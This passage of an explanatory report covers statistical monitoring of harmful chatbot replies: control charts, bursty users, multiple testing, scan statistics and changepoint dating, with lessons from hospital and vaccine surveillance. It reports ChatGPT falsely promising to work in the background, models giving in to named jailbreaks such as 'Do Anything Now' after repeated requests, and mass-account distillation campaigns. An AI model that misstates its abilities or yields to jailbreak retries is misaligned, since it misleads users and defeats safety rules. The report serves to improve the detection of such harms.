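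On four datasets with artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its detections were false. A simpler method that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, with 41% false. On US census data, where the shifts between states and years were real, the method detected only 48% of harmful shifts, but fewer than 2% of its detections were false. These results suggest that label-free monitoring can work for large, common errors, but they don't support using it to detect a change of a few events per 100,000.

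### Users' reactions as a signal

Users sometimes show that something has gone wrong without reporting it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had language models search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, then judge whether ChatGPT had done something to cause it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models' behaviour.

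User sentiment can help find kinds of failure that nobody has written a grader for. One user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro and lost data when the macro deleted entire rows. The fault was hard to see until the user complained. In another conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. OpenAI's more capable models were better at finding real problems this way and at judging how serious they were. According to Sheahan, OpenAI uses sentiment only to find conversations worth inspecting, and does not train models to improve it.

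Worsening mood is a weak signal for tracking the rate of a known harm. A twofold increase in violations is much smaller than the 6- to 11-fold gain that Pinterest got from its risk scores, and people become upset for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The signal can also miss serious harms, since someone who asks for weapon instructions and gets them has no reason to be unhappy with the reply.

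## What if harmful outputs come in bursts from a few users?

Even with a perfect judge, the charts would still assume that harmful replies occur independently. But people who want a harmful reply often keep asking until they get one. In one set of risky WildChat conversations with GPT-3.5 studied in *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), 41% of the messages after a refusal were blank. A blank message makes the model try again, and it often then produced what it had refused. Of the non-blank messages, 78% repeated or escalated the request. If a model refuses a request 19 times in 20, a user who asks 100 times will still get about five harmful replies.

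### Ten events from two people

Suppose that in the running example, each user behind the harmful outputs contributes exactly 5, and an average of 2 such users appear each week, independently of one another. The weekly count still averages 10. The number of these users is Poisson with a variance of 2, and multiplying a count by 5 multiplies its variance by 25, so the weekly count has a variance of 50 instead of 10.

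With these bursts, the developer's limit of 19 gives a false alarm about every 7 weeks on average, instead of about every 140. Any week with four or more of these users reaches the limit. That happens in about 14% of weeks even though the model has not changed, compared with 0.7% if events were independent. The output-by-output CUSUM does worse. If each user's five events arrive together, each burst adds about 3.5 to a chart with a limit of 4.88, so two bursts within a day and a half set off the alarm. The chart was designed to give one false alarm a year, but it gives one about every two weeks.

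Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion and measure it with the index of dispersion, which is the variance of a count divided by its mean. It is 1 for a Poisson count and 5 in this example. If bursts arrive independently and m is the number of events in a burst, then λ bursts a week give a mean of λ · E(m) and a variance of λ · E(m²), where E denotes an average. The index is therefore

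I = E(m²)/E(m)

A developer can calculate it from a log by squaring each user's number of harmful replies, adding the squares and dividing by the total number of harmful replies.

The index squares each user's count, so one heavy user can dominate it. Suppose there are 10 events a week on average. Six come from people who contribute one each, and about once every five weeks one user contributes 20, which averages 4 a week. The average user contributes 1.6 events, but the index is (6 × 1 + 0.2 × 400)/10, or 8.6.

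Overdispersion also delays the detection of real rises, because the number of events needed grows in proportion to the dispersion index. Detecting a doubling against a known baseline takes about 9 baseline events when events are independent and about 45, or four and a half weeks of grading, when the index is 5.

### How much clustering survives sampling

Grading a random sample of replies breaks up most bursts. If the developer grades a share s of all replies, and the index for the full traffic is I, the index for the graded sample is 1 + s(I − 1). If the developer grades one reply in fifty, a person who gets five harmful replies in an evening will usually add none to the count. Even if every harmful reply came from a user like that, the index would be only 1.08. A user would need about 250 harmful replies in a week to add about five to the count. The number graded would then vary around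 five, which raises the index to about 6 but leaves the false alarm rate at 14%. The main danger therefore comes from automated use and organised campaigns, along with a few very persistent people.

A developer who grades whole conversations and counts every harmful reply in them loses this protection. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, examined 705 conversations from a collection assembled to study delusions linked to chatbots. After a reply that encouraged the user to stay for the chatbot's own sake, the next reply did the same 7.3 times as often as replies did overall. After a reply in which the chatbot claimed to have emotions, the next reply made such a claim 3.6 times as often as replies did overall.

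These multiples show that replies within a conversation are not independent, but they don't show how strongly rare harms cluster, because the detector flagged at least one risky behaviour in 14.9% of replies. For a harm that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies, a multiple of 7.3 would raise the chance that the next reply is also harmful to about 37 in 100,000, which would produce hardly any bursts. For bursts to average five harmful replies, each harmful reply would need about an 80% chance of leading to another.

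### How concentrated is harmful use?

*WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the WildChat data, counted uses of seven jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules. Many were exact copies of text circulating online. For example, 211 users sent a prompt called Narotica 3,903 times, and the moderation tools flagged 62% of the replies, or about 11 per user. Another 531 users sent "Do Anything Now" 2,337 times, but it worked only 16% of the time, which is less than one flagged reply per user. The two prompts pose different problems for a chart because Narotica produces bursts from individuals, while "Do Anything Now" spreads thinly across many people.

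Total use is also concentrated. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* excluded WildChat addresses that looked shared or unusually busy, which removed 0.2% of the addresses and about a fifth of the conversations. In the WildChat data that Gupta and colleagues studied, the fiction conversations dominated by a few heavy users made up 71% of the English conversations flagged as toxic. Of the 36,410 conversations in Kireyev's largest risky group, 92.9% came from addresses that appeared more than once. In the GPT-3.5 group, accounting for repeat users made the uncertainty in the estimated effect of a refusal 6.55 times larger, so the 29,936 conversations carried about as much information as 700 independent ones.

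Evidence from social networks is mixed. On Moltbook, a network for AI agents, *Form Without Function* (2026) found that ten accounts produced 20.5% of all toxic, manipulative or malicious items. Those ten accounts alone are enough to make the index of dispersion for the full record at least 2,900. But *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that on another network of AI agents, most toxic posts came from many moderately toxic accounts. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) reported the same pattern among people.

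Harmful events can be far from independent even when they are spread over many accounts. In *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022), 3.1% of commenting accounts had posted at least one toxic comment. These 929,000 accounts posted 14 million toxic comments, an average of 15 each, and the index can't be lower than the average. An AI developer would have to calculate the index for each harm from its own log of signed-in users, because these figures come from Reddit.

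### Counting people instead of replies

The simplest remedy is to count the users who received at least one harmful graded reply. In the uneven example, with an index of 8.6, there are about 6.2 such users a week, and their count is Poisson if they act independently. The developer can then detect a doubling in affected users in about a week and a half, compared with nearly eight weeks for a doubling in harmful replies.

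If people who already receive harmful replies start getting twice as many, the number of affected users stays nearly the same, so a chart of users will not show the rise. Capping the number of events counted per user is a compromise. With a cap of three, the index in the uneven example falls from 8.6 to 1.2, and a user who goes from one event to three still affects the count. But a capped count no longer measures the share of replies that are harmful. A developer who starts capping halfway through a series will also create a false fall, like the drop in WildChat's share of fiction when Gupta and colleagues counted one conversation per user.

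For some harms, the user or the conversation is the natural unit to count anyway. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* points out that a message can seem harmless on its own while a pattern across conversations suggests something more worrying. A count of harmful messages would miss such a case.

### Widening the limits

A developer who wants to keep counting replies can raise the alarm limit to allow for the extra variation. In the quasi-Poisson approach, the variance is the mean multiplied by a constant φ, the index of dispersion. If O is the observed count and E the expected count, the developer calculates

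z = 2(√O − √E)/√φ

and raises an alarm when z is too large. A count of 19 against an expected 10 gives z = 2.4 for independent events, but only 1.1 when φ is 5. To keep false alarms below 1% of weeks, the limit has to rise from 19 to 34. If the number of five-event users then doubles from two to four a week, the count reaches the new limit in only 11% of weeks, compared with 62% when events are independent and the limit is 19.

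The negative binomial distribution is an alternative with variance μ + μ²/k, where μ is the mean and a small k means more extra variation. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, used it to compare an expert ranking of security risks with public incident records, because real incident counts vary more than the Poisson formula allows. With a mean of 10 and a variance of 50, k is 2.5 and the limit is again 34. If the expected count rises to 30 events a week, the two approaches give different variances, 150 for the quasi-Poisson and 390 for the negative binomial.

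Self-exciting models describe bursts by letting each event temporarily raise the chance of another. The statistician Alan Hawkes introduced them in 1971, and seismologists use them for aftershocks. The rate at any time is a constant background rate plus a contribution from each recent event that fades with time. If each event triggers n others on average, with n below 1, the average burst has 1/(1 − n) events and the index of dispersion over long periods is 1/(1 − n)². An index of 5 therefore means that each event triggers about 0.55 others on average.

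A developer can use such a model to check whether the background rate has risen or each event now triggers more events. But the model has at least three parameters, and ten graded events a week provide little data for estimating them. Sampling one reply in fifty also misses most of the triggered events. The method suits harms that a classifier can flag across all traffic, as long as the classifier's false flags don't also come in bursts.

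### Bursts or a drifting baseline

Counts can also vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts because the underlying rate changes from week to week, as it did within OpenAI's deployments. If the true rate varies around its average with a standard deviation of 25% of that average, a count with mean μ has variance μ + 0.0625μ², the same form as the negative binomial, and the index is 1 + 0.0625μ. The index is then 1.6 for a harm with 10 events a week and 12 for one with 177, the number that GPT-5.2's rate of sexual content would give in the example.

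Grading replies from more users reduces the relative noise from bursts because the sample includes more of them. But it can't reduce the noise from drift below 25%, however large the sample. A developer who mistakes drift for bursts may therefore spend money on extra grading that doesn't improve detection.

To tell them apart, the developer can randomly split users into two halves and chart each half separately.

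| What to look at | If the cause is bursts from individual users | If the cause is a drifting baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The two halves in the same week | Vary independently | Rise and fall together |
| The index when the number of graded users doubles | Stays the same | Its excess over 1 doubles |
| Neighbouring weeks | Unrelated, unless the same users persist | Similar, if the drift is slow |

For a harm with 10 events a week and 25% drift, the correlation between the halves would be only about 0.24, and the developer would need around 70 weeks of data to distinguish it from zero. For the harm with 177 events a week, the correlation would be about 0.85 and detectable within a couple of months. A campaign that uses many accounts appears in both halves, so it looks like drift in this test.

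### What the health-care regulators did

English hospital regulators faced both kinds of extra variation. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes the methods used to monitor hospital organisations called trusts. On some measures, most trusts appeared abnormal when the analysis allowed only for chance. The paper lists possible causes, including poor risk adjustment, policy choices, real differences in the quality of care, and samples so large that trivial differences pass a significance test.

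The estimate of φ is the average of the squared z-scores across trusts. A few very bad trusts would inflate φ and make themselves harder to detect. Winsorizing the scores first reduces this effect, for example by setting the highest and lowest 10% to the nearest value in the remaining 80%. A chatbot developer should do the same with past weeks, or last year's attack will widen the limits and make the next one harder to detect.

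Multiplying by φ widens every trust's limits by the same proportion, which makes sense when each trust's own results are noisier than the formula assumes. The additive alternative assumes each trust has its own true rate and adds the variance of those rates, τ², to the sampling variance. Its effect is greatest for large trusts, because their sampling error is small. Spiegelhalter and colleagues usually found that the additive version fitted better.

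In data on deaths after emergency admission in the third quarter of 2006, the multiplicative adjustment doubled the width of the limits, and the trust at Mid Staffordshire fell inside them, but it remained outside with the additive adjustment. An investigation that began in 2008 concluded that the trust had sustained excess mortality.

By measuring each trust repeatedly, the regulators could separate the two kinds of variation. Differences between one trust's successive results reflect noise within the trust, including clustering, while differences that persist between trusts show that their baselines differ. The random halves above work in the same way, with weeks in place of trusts. The regulators could compare a trust with its own past, using only the variation within trusts, or with all the others, using both kinds. For a developer watching one model, the relevant comparison is with that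 model's own past. The multiplicative adjustment fits bursts better, although the regulators preferred a different one.

### When the burst is the harm

All these remedies give bursts less weight, but a burst may be what the developer needs to catch. A user with 20 graded events in a week has probably received about 1,000 harmful replies, and somebody should look at that account even if the model has not changed. The widened limit could also hide a new jailbreak. Suppose one spreads on a forum and 15 more people each contribute one graded event. The weekly count would rise from 10 to about 25, which is below the widened limit of about 44 at an index of 8.6, but the number of affected users would jump from about 6 to 21.

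A developer can handle both cases by running a chart of harmful replies and a chart of affected users side by side. The reply chart should keep its ordinary Poisson limit, and the developer should expect heavy users to push the count above it.

| Reply chart | User chart | Likely explanation | What to look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | Quiet | One or a few persistent users, or a program | The accounts with the most events |
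| Signals | Signals | A worse model, a spreading jailbreak or a campaign | Whether the requests resemble one another |
| Quiet | Signals | More people affected, with fewer events each | New users and recent changes in the product |

In the uneven example, the reply chart would signal about once every five weeks because of a heavy user. The developer can handle that many alarms, since checking whether one account dominates the count takes minutes. Most of the alarms would help the developer find abuse but would not be evidence about the model.

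Counting users works only if the developer can tell them apart. Gupta and colleagues merged WildChat addresses in the same area that sent nearly identical requests, which reduced 12,947 addresses to about 10,000 estimated users. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reported a much larger case, in which Anthropic had found a single proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network was meant to copy Claude's abilities, not to obtain harmful replies, but the same arrangement would make one attacker look like thousands of independent users in a count of users.

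The developer can group near-identical requests, whichever accounts send them, and count each group as one campaign. This method can't distinguish 531 separate people who copied the same jailbreak from one person with 531 accounts. The developer can also search for the group of requests with the highest rate of harm, although that search needs its own allowance for chance. The timing of a campaign can mislead too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a campaign by the AI developer MiniMax that redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. If a campaign seeking harmful replies did the same, both charts could rise the day after a release even if the new model were no worse than the old one.

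## How should alarms be handled when hundreds of harms are watched at once?

A chatbot developer that tracks 20 harm categories in ten languages on three products has 600 streams of weekly counts to watch. Suppose every stream has the running example's 10 expected events a week and its weekly limit of 19, which an unchanged model reaches in 0.7% of weeks. Across 600 streams, that limit would produce about four false alarms a week, or more than 200 a year, and only about one week in 75 would pass without one.

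### Limiting any false alarm, or the share that are false

One remedy is to make each test stricter to limit the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false alarm among all the tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps this rate below 5% by dividing the 5% equally among the 600 tests, so each gets 0.0083%. OpenAI divided its 5% in the same way when it allowed for up to ten unknown types of misbehaviour. For a stream with 10 expected events a week, correcting for 600 tests raises the limit from 19 to 25. If the rate doubles, the count reaches the new limit in only 16% of weeks, compared with 62% for the old one.

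A developer who can investigate several alarms a week may prefer to limit the share of alarms that are false. The false discovery rate is the expected share, counted as zero when there are no alarms. The standard way to control it is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (1995). To keep the rate at or below 10%, the developer sorts the 600 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 10%/600. The k streams with the smallest p-values then raise alarms. If only one stream raises an alarm, its p-value must be at most about 0.017%, but the limit loosens for every stream when many have strong evidence.

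The table compares the rules in a week when nothing has changed and in a week when an update has doubled the rate in 30 of the 600 streams.

| Rule | False alarms, nothing changed | Doubled streams found, out of 30 | False alarms, 30 streams doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 19 in every stream | 4.3 | 19 | 4.1 |
| False discovery rate below 10% | about 0.1 | 13 | 0.9 |
| Bonferroni, limit of 25 | 0.03 | 5 | 0.03 |

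Under the second rule, the limit is 24 in a quiet week and usually 21 in the week after the update. The 10% applies to the whole list of alarms, but the weakest alarms are less reliable. About one in six alarms from streams with exactly 21 events would be false. All three rules assume Poisson counts, so bursts of events from a few users would cause more false alarms under each rule.

### What the promises mean over an endless series of weeks

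Both guarantees apply to one week's tests. Even with the Bonferroni limit of 25, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 77%. If the developer spreads the 5% chance of a false alarm over a year's 31,200 tests, the limit rises to 29, which a stream whose rate has doubled reaches in only 3% of weeks. A guarantee with no end date needs a limit that keeps rising, and *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review of the field, notes that a rising limit makes late changes slow to detect.

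Controlling the false discovery rate each week does not control it over a year. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule raises about four false alarms a year in weeks when no stream has really changed. If two streams a year really change and the developer catches both, roughly two-thirds of the year's alarms are still false, although the rule met its 10% target every week.

*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) proves a general version of this. Any method with a finite average run length eventually raises a false alarm, and a longer average run length only delays it. If no stream ever changes, anyone who reports at the first alarm reports only false discoveries, so the worst-case false discovery rate is 100%.

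One proposal is to divide the error rate by the expected length of monitoring, a measure called error over patience. With a limit of 1% a week, a report that comes after an expected 10 weeks has a false discovery rate of at most 10%, and one that comes after an expected 50 weeks has a rate of at most 50%. The method keeps an e-detector (the restarted betting capital described earlier) for each stream and applies a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg rule to the 600 values. At 1% a week, a single changed stream must reach a value of 60,000, which takes about three typical weeks after a doubling. If 30 streams double together, each must reach only 2,000, which takes about two typical weeks.

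This method can handle streams that depend on one another, as long as each e-detector stays valid when the developer uses information from all the streams. The streams in the example depend on one another because the judge checks the same reply for 20 categories and one user may add events to several.

Ordinary CUSUM charts also work well with many streams if the developer limits the total number of false alarms. With the weekly Bonferroni limit of 25, the 600 streams together give about three false alarms every two years. To match that, each CUSUM must average about 400 years between false alarms. Raising a CUSUM's limit adds little delay, so the chart still detects a doubling in about 2.6 weeks, compared with more than six weeks for the weekly limit of 25.

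### Scan statistics

The tests so far assume that the developer chose the streams and weeks in advance. In practice, someone often notices a high count first and tests it afterwards. Suppose the worst week of the past year had 18 events. With an unchanged model, the worst of 52 weeks has 18 or more events about half the time, even though any single week has only a 1.4% chance of reaching 18.

The scan statistic, which the biostatistician Martin Kulldorff developed for disease clusters, allows for this kind of selection. With a known baseline, it works as follows:

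1. List every window that could count as a cluster, such as the most recent week, the most recent two weeks and so on up to twelve.
2. For each window, compare the observed count c with the expected count μ. If c is larger, calculate the log-likelihood ratio, μ − c + c · ln(c/μ). Otherwise the score is zero.
3. Keep the largest score.
4. Simulate thousands of data sets in which nothing has changed, run the same search on each, and keep each one's largest score.
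5. Rank the real score among the simulated ones. If it ranks 20th among 10,000 scores, counting itself, the p-value is 0.2%.

The developer can use the score to compare windows of different lengths. Suppose the latest week has 18 events against 10 expected, the latest four weeks have 58 against 40, and the latest eight have 104 against 80. The scores are 2.6, 3.6 and 3.3, so the four-week window gives the strongest evidence of a rise, although the single week has the highest ratio of observed to expected events.

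The correction works because every simulated data set is searched for its most suspicious window in the same way as the real data. The p-value is the probability that an unchanged model's most suspicious window would look at least as suspicious as the one observed. *Evaluating cluster alarms* used a version that searches over both place and time to assess reports of excess brain cancer in Los Alamos, New Mexico. The excess was not statistically significant after allowing for the search.

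#### Searching a tree of categories

The same search can run over groups of streams. A tree-based scan arranges categories in a hierarchy and scores every branch and every leaf. In drug safety, *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* describes testing both paralytic ileus (a paralysis of the bowel) and the whole branch of digestive diseases. A developer could place "instructions for explosives" under "weapons" and "weapons" under "violence". A small rise across a whole branch can then trigger an alarm even if no single category does, and the simulations allow for the overlap between branches.

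New York City's health department has used this method every week on genetic data from infections. In *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data*, Greene, Latash and colleagues (2025) describe searching the Covid-19 family tree for variants whose share of cases had recently grown. They shuffled the dates of the cases to simulate data in which no variant's share had changed. To allow for repeated weekly searches, they converted each p-value into a recurrence interval, the length of weekly monitoring in which chance alone would produce, on average, one cluster at least as unusual. On 22 June 2023, a search of 200 branches flagged the variant EG.5.1, which had 11 cases against 2.5 expected, with a recurrence interval of 35 years. The World Health Organization named its parent lineage, EG.5, a variant of interest seven weeks later.

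For *Salmonella* infections, the department accepted any cluster with a recurrence interval of at least 100 days, so chance alone should produce three or four a year. It found 17 clusters in the first year. Two came from laboratories sequencing the same patient's sample twice, and the other 15 were worth investigating. Investigators found no common source for seven of the 15, some of which may have occurred by chance.

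A tree-based scan can find only what its labels distinguish. Several related Covid variants had circulated in New York for more than a month before the scan flagged them, because the naming software still labeled them as an older variant. A judge that puts a new kind of harm in an old category would cause the same delay. The New York scan also compares each branch's share of the total, so no share would change if every category of harm rose by the same proportion. The developer therefore needs a separate chart of the total.

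Searching for more harms at once makes each one harder to detect. *Safety signal identification for COVID-19 bivalent booster vaccination using tree-based scan statistics* (2023) searched more than 60,000 possible outcomes after 1.3 million booster doses. It found no clusters after Moderna's vaccine. It found clusters of unspecified adverse effects in the first three days after Pfizer's, and of respiratory illnesses, including influenza, several weeks later. The researchers attributed the respiratory clusters to the winter season, which the simulations' correction for the size of the search could not account for.

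Categories with no past events are also a weak point. In *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance*, a review of 44 studies, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite simulations in which small samples with zero background counts led to inaccurate alerts and too many false alarms.

### Vaccine monitoring and the maximised SPRT

Researchers at the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network that links vaccination records to later diagnoses, first used Wald's test for weekly monitoring. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes how the result for one new childhood vaccine depended on the size of increase they had chosen in advance to test for. A test for a doubling of risk signalled a problem, while a test for a 20% increase indicated no added risk.

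The running example gives a similar contradiction in the opposite direction. If the rate rises by 20%, to 12 events a week, the sum for a 20% rise gains about 0.2 a week and eventually signals. The sum for a doubling loses about 1.7 a week, so that test accepts the baseline. Each sum only compares how well two rates fit, and the true rate may be neither.

Kulldorff's solution, the maximised SPRT, uses whichever raised rate fits the data best. For Poisson counts, its score is the same as the scan statistic's, μ − c + c · ln(c/μ), where c and μ are now the observed and expected counts since monitoring began. The analyst chooses an acceptable chance of a false alarm and a maximum length of monitoring. Kulldorff and Silva (2017), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, calculated exact alarm limits for a 5% chance of a false alarm. The limit is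 3.63 if monitoring stops after 20 expected events and 3.95 if it stops after 100.

In the running example, two weeks of grading produces 20 expected events. If the rate has doubled from the start, the test has a 92% chance of signaling within that time, on average after about five days. For a 1.5-fold rise the chance is 45%, but it reaches 98% if monitoring continues for ten weeks. Kulldorff and Silva also found that waiting for a minimum number of events can help. Requiring at least six events raises the chance of catching the doubling to 95% and slightly shortens the average time to the signal, because ruling out very early alarms allows a lower limit later.

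The test suits a new vaccine or a new model release, where any added risk is probably there from the first day. Like the other running sums that never restart, it is slow to detect a later rise. If the rate doubles after a normal year, the test takes about seven weeks to signal, compared with about one week if the rate has been double from the start.

Over three years, the network covered 9.2 million people a year and monitored five vaccines weekly, each for five to seven outcomes chosen in advance (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011, *Active surveillance for adverse events*). Nine of the ten signals that appeared proved spurious. The Global Vaccine Data Network's *Vaccine safety signals* identifies the real one as febrile seizures. Davis explains that young children who received a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox had about twice the seizure risk of children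 who received the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection (a ratio of 1.98, with a 95% interval from 1.43 to 2.73). US health officials then recommended separate injections for the first dose, unless parents preferred the combined vaccine.

If each of the 25 to 35 combinations of vaccine and outcome had a 5% chance of a false alarm, chance would explain only one or two of the nine false signals. Yih and colleagues list other causes, including imprecise background rates, changes in how doctors coded diagnoses, and unsuitable comparison groups. A stricter correction for multiple testing would therefore have done little to prevent most of the false signals and might have delayed the real one. For an AI developer, the equivalent causes are a poorly estimated baseline, a change to the judge, and a shift in traffic.

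Other evidence on the method is favourable but limited. According to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, a test on the past records of about eight million people found known risks for four of five drugs and gave no signal for two drugs included as harmless controls. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review by Pfizer employees, found 18 recent studies of rapid vaccine monitoring, only six of which followed detection with a more rigorous study. In one case, an early signal suggested a fivefold higher risk of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, from a shingles vaccine, but the increase did not last.

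### How the English regulator chose which alarms to follow

Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe a system, begun in 2007, that let England's health-care regulator follow deaths in about 1,200 patient groups at each of 160 hospital trusts, or roughly 200,000 CUSUM charts. They rejected family-wise control because they expected many trusts to have real problems, and aimed for a false discovery rate below 10%.

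If the limit moves with the data, the same results might raise an alarm one quarter and not the next, which is hard to explain to a hospital. The regulator found that the 10% target usually led to a p-value limit near 0.001, so it adopted that as a fixed limit. The system then produced about 30 alerts a quarter. At that limit, 200,000 charts with no real change would show about 200 false alerts at any one time, so the number of charts able to trigger an alert must have been far smaller. Many patient groups were small, and the regulator combined some of them into larger groups of related conditions.

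Staff first checked whether the hospital's data recording or an unusual mix of patients had caused an alert. Of 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008, they raised 42 with the trust concerned, usually by asking for more information. In 2009–10, about 30% of alerts led the trust to adopt an improvement plan. Repeated alerts and poor explanations from the trust, which had blamed its coding of diagnoses, led to the investigation at Mid Staffordshire.

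The 30% is hard to interpret, because a hospital that looks closely at its care will often find something to improve. The regulator's separate inspection programme offers a better comparison. It used more than 1,700 items of data to identify the trusts that looked riskiest, and inspectors visited those and a random sample of the others. In 2006, inspectors found that trusts had failed 26% of the standards checked in risk-based inspections, against 13% in random ones. The data therefore helped, although random visits also found many problems. A developer can copy this design by reading harmful replies from a few randomly chosen quiet streams each week. If reviewers find as many faults in those streams as in the ones that raised alarms, the alarms are adding little.

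In the discussion published with the paper, Ian Hunt objected that the ability to find real problems typically drops sharply as the number of tests grows, and that the regulator had not addressed this. By the square-root formula, a Bonferroni correction for 600 streams raises the number of baseline events needed to detect a doubling from 9 to about 31. This makes detection much harder for a stream with 10 events a week and impossible for a stream with almost none.

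### Pooling small streams

To expect 10 events a week in each of the 600 streams, the developer would have to grade 6 million replies a week, or 200,000 for each of the 30 combinations of language and product. If the developer grades only 200,000 a week in total, an average stream would have about one event every three weeks. Four events in three weeks would then be four times the baseline rate, but chance alone would produce four or more in about 11 of the 600 streams.

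A hierarchical model assumes that the streams' true rates vary around a common average and estimates how widely they vary. It then combines each stream's own data with that average. In a common version, the estimated ratio of a stream's rate to its baseline is

(k + O)/(k + E)

where O is the observed count, E is the expected count, and k is larger when the streams resemble one another more closely. If the true ratios have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 50%, k is 4. The stream with four events against one expected gets an estimate of 8/5, or 1.6. A large stream with 400 events against 100 expected has the same raw ratio, but its estimate is 3.9, because its own data far outweigh the average.

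Pooling also improves baselines. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe Taunton and Somerset, a trust that had 37 cases of the bloodstream infection MRSA in one year and 23 in the next. The government used the 23 as the baseline for the trust's yearly reduction targets. The trust then had 40, 41 and 38 cases over the next three years and missed its target each time. The 23 was probably partly luck, and the regulator's statisticians recommend moving such baselines towards the average of similar trusts. A developer who sets 600 baselines from a few weeks of data will set many of them too low by chance, and a return to the usual rate will then look like a rise.

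Pooling can hide harm to small groups. If the rate in the small stream really had quadrupled, the pooled estimate would still show a 60% rise on average, while the estimate for a large group with the same problem would be accurate. People who use the chatbot in a less common language would wait longest for help. The chatbot may also be worse in less common languages generally, in which case pooling pulls their estimates towards an average set by more common ones.

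Separate charts would not protect these users either, because the expected counts are too low for any limit to work, as they were at the small German hospitals. Reporting only the pooled average is also part of the problem. In the example, the model's probability that the stream's rate has more than doubled rises from 4% before the data to 22% after, which is too low for an alarm but a good reason to look further. If the model's assumptions hold and the developer raises alarms only when this probability reaches 90%, at most a tenth of the alarms will be false on average, however many streams there are.

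The better protection is to collect more data where the pooled estimate is uncertain. A hospital can't create more patients, but a chatbot developer can grade more replies because it normally grades only a small share of its traffic. Raising the sample for that language and product from about 6,700 to 60,000 replies a week would give nine expected events in three weeks. After a fourfold rise, there would be about 36 events and the pooled estimate would be 3.1. The extra grading would add about a quarter to the developer's usual weekly effort, so it is practical for a few suspicious or high-risk groups at a time but not for all 30 combinations.

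## After an alarm, when did the rate change and what should be checked?

An alarm comes after the rise that triggers it. The developer needs to know when the rise began, which statisticians call the changepoint, to work out what could have caused it and how many users it has affected.

### Trying every possible date

Suppose the developer grades 200,000 outputs a week for ten weeks and finds 9, 12, 8, 11, 10, 7, 16, 13, 19 and 18 harmful ones. The weekly CUSUM described earlier, with a reference value of 14 and a limit of 7, signals in week 10. To estimate when the rate rose, the developer tries every possible split of the series, fits one rate before the split and another after it, and picks the split that makes the counts most probable.

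Scrucca (2016), in *On some extensions to GA package*, writes the log-likelihood of a split as the sum of the log-probabilities of the counts before and after it. If the first k of n weeks contain A events and the rest contain B, the best-fitting Poisson rates are A/k and B/(n − k), and the sum simplifies to

ℓ(k) = A · ln(A/k) + B · ln(B/(n − k)) + a constant

The constant is the same for every split. If the number of graded outputs varies from week to week, the developer replaces k and n − k with the number of outputs graded in each part. The table shows the six splits nearest the alarm.

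| Last week at the old rate | Events a week before | Events a week after | Gain in log-likelihood over a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 14.6 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 9.5 | 16.5 | 4.7 |
| 7 | 10.4 | 16.7 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 10.8 | 18.5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 11.7 | 18.0 | 1.3 |

The best-fitting split puts the start of the rise in week 7. By a common rule of thumb, an approximate 95% interval includes every week whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum, so weeks 7, 8 and 9 are all plausible.

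Scrucca applied the method to a record of 191 British coal-mining disasters between 1851 and 1962 that each killed at least ten people. The best split gives 3.10 disasters a year through 1891 and 0.90 a year afterwards. The gain over a constant rate is 35 units, so chance can't explain the fall. Its date is much less certain, because by the same rule the last year at the old rate could be any from 1886 to 1893.

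A longer record would hardly narrow that interval, because only the counts near the change help distinguish neighbouring dates. In large samples, the 95% interval extends roughly 2.75/(√λ₁ − √λ₀)² periods on each side, where λ₀ and λ₁ are the expected counts per period before and after the change. For the coal mines this gives about four years on each side, which agrees with the result above. For a rise from 10 to 20 events a week it gives about a week and a half, and for a rise from 10 to 15 more than five weeks.

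The developer can narrow the interval by grading more replies from the weeks around the estimated date, but has to do this before the logs expire. With five times as many graded replies, the developer could date a doubling to within about two days either way.

### The chart's own estimate

The last time a CUSUM chart stood at zero is a quick estimate of when the rate changed. In the example, that was the end of week 6, so the rise again appears to start in week 7. If the two rates are exactly the ones the chart assumes, this is the most likely date, because the chart's value is the largest total that the weights reach over any stretch ending now, and that stretch begins just after the last zero. *Bias of Estimator of Change Point Detected by a CUSUM Procedure* (Wu, 2004) studies this estimate for a family of distributions that includes the Poisson.

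If the rise is smaller than the chart is designed for, the estimated date of the change tends to be late, because the chart often falls back to zero after the rise has begun. *Estimation of Change-point and Post-change Means by Adaptive CUSUM Procedures* (Wu, 2015) simulated a chart that was initially set for a shift of one standard deviation and adjusted as data arrived. When the true shift was half that size, the alarm came 39 observations after the change on average, and the estimated date was 13 observations late. A developer who trusted a late date could wrongly rule out the release that caused the rise.

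### The Bayesian version

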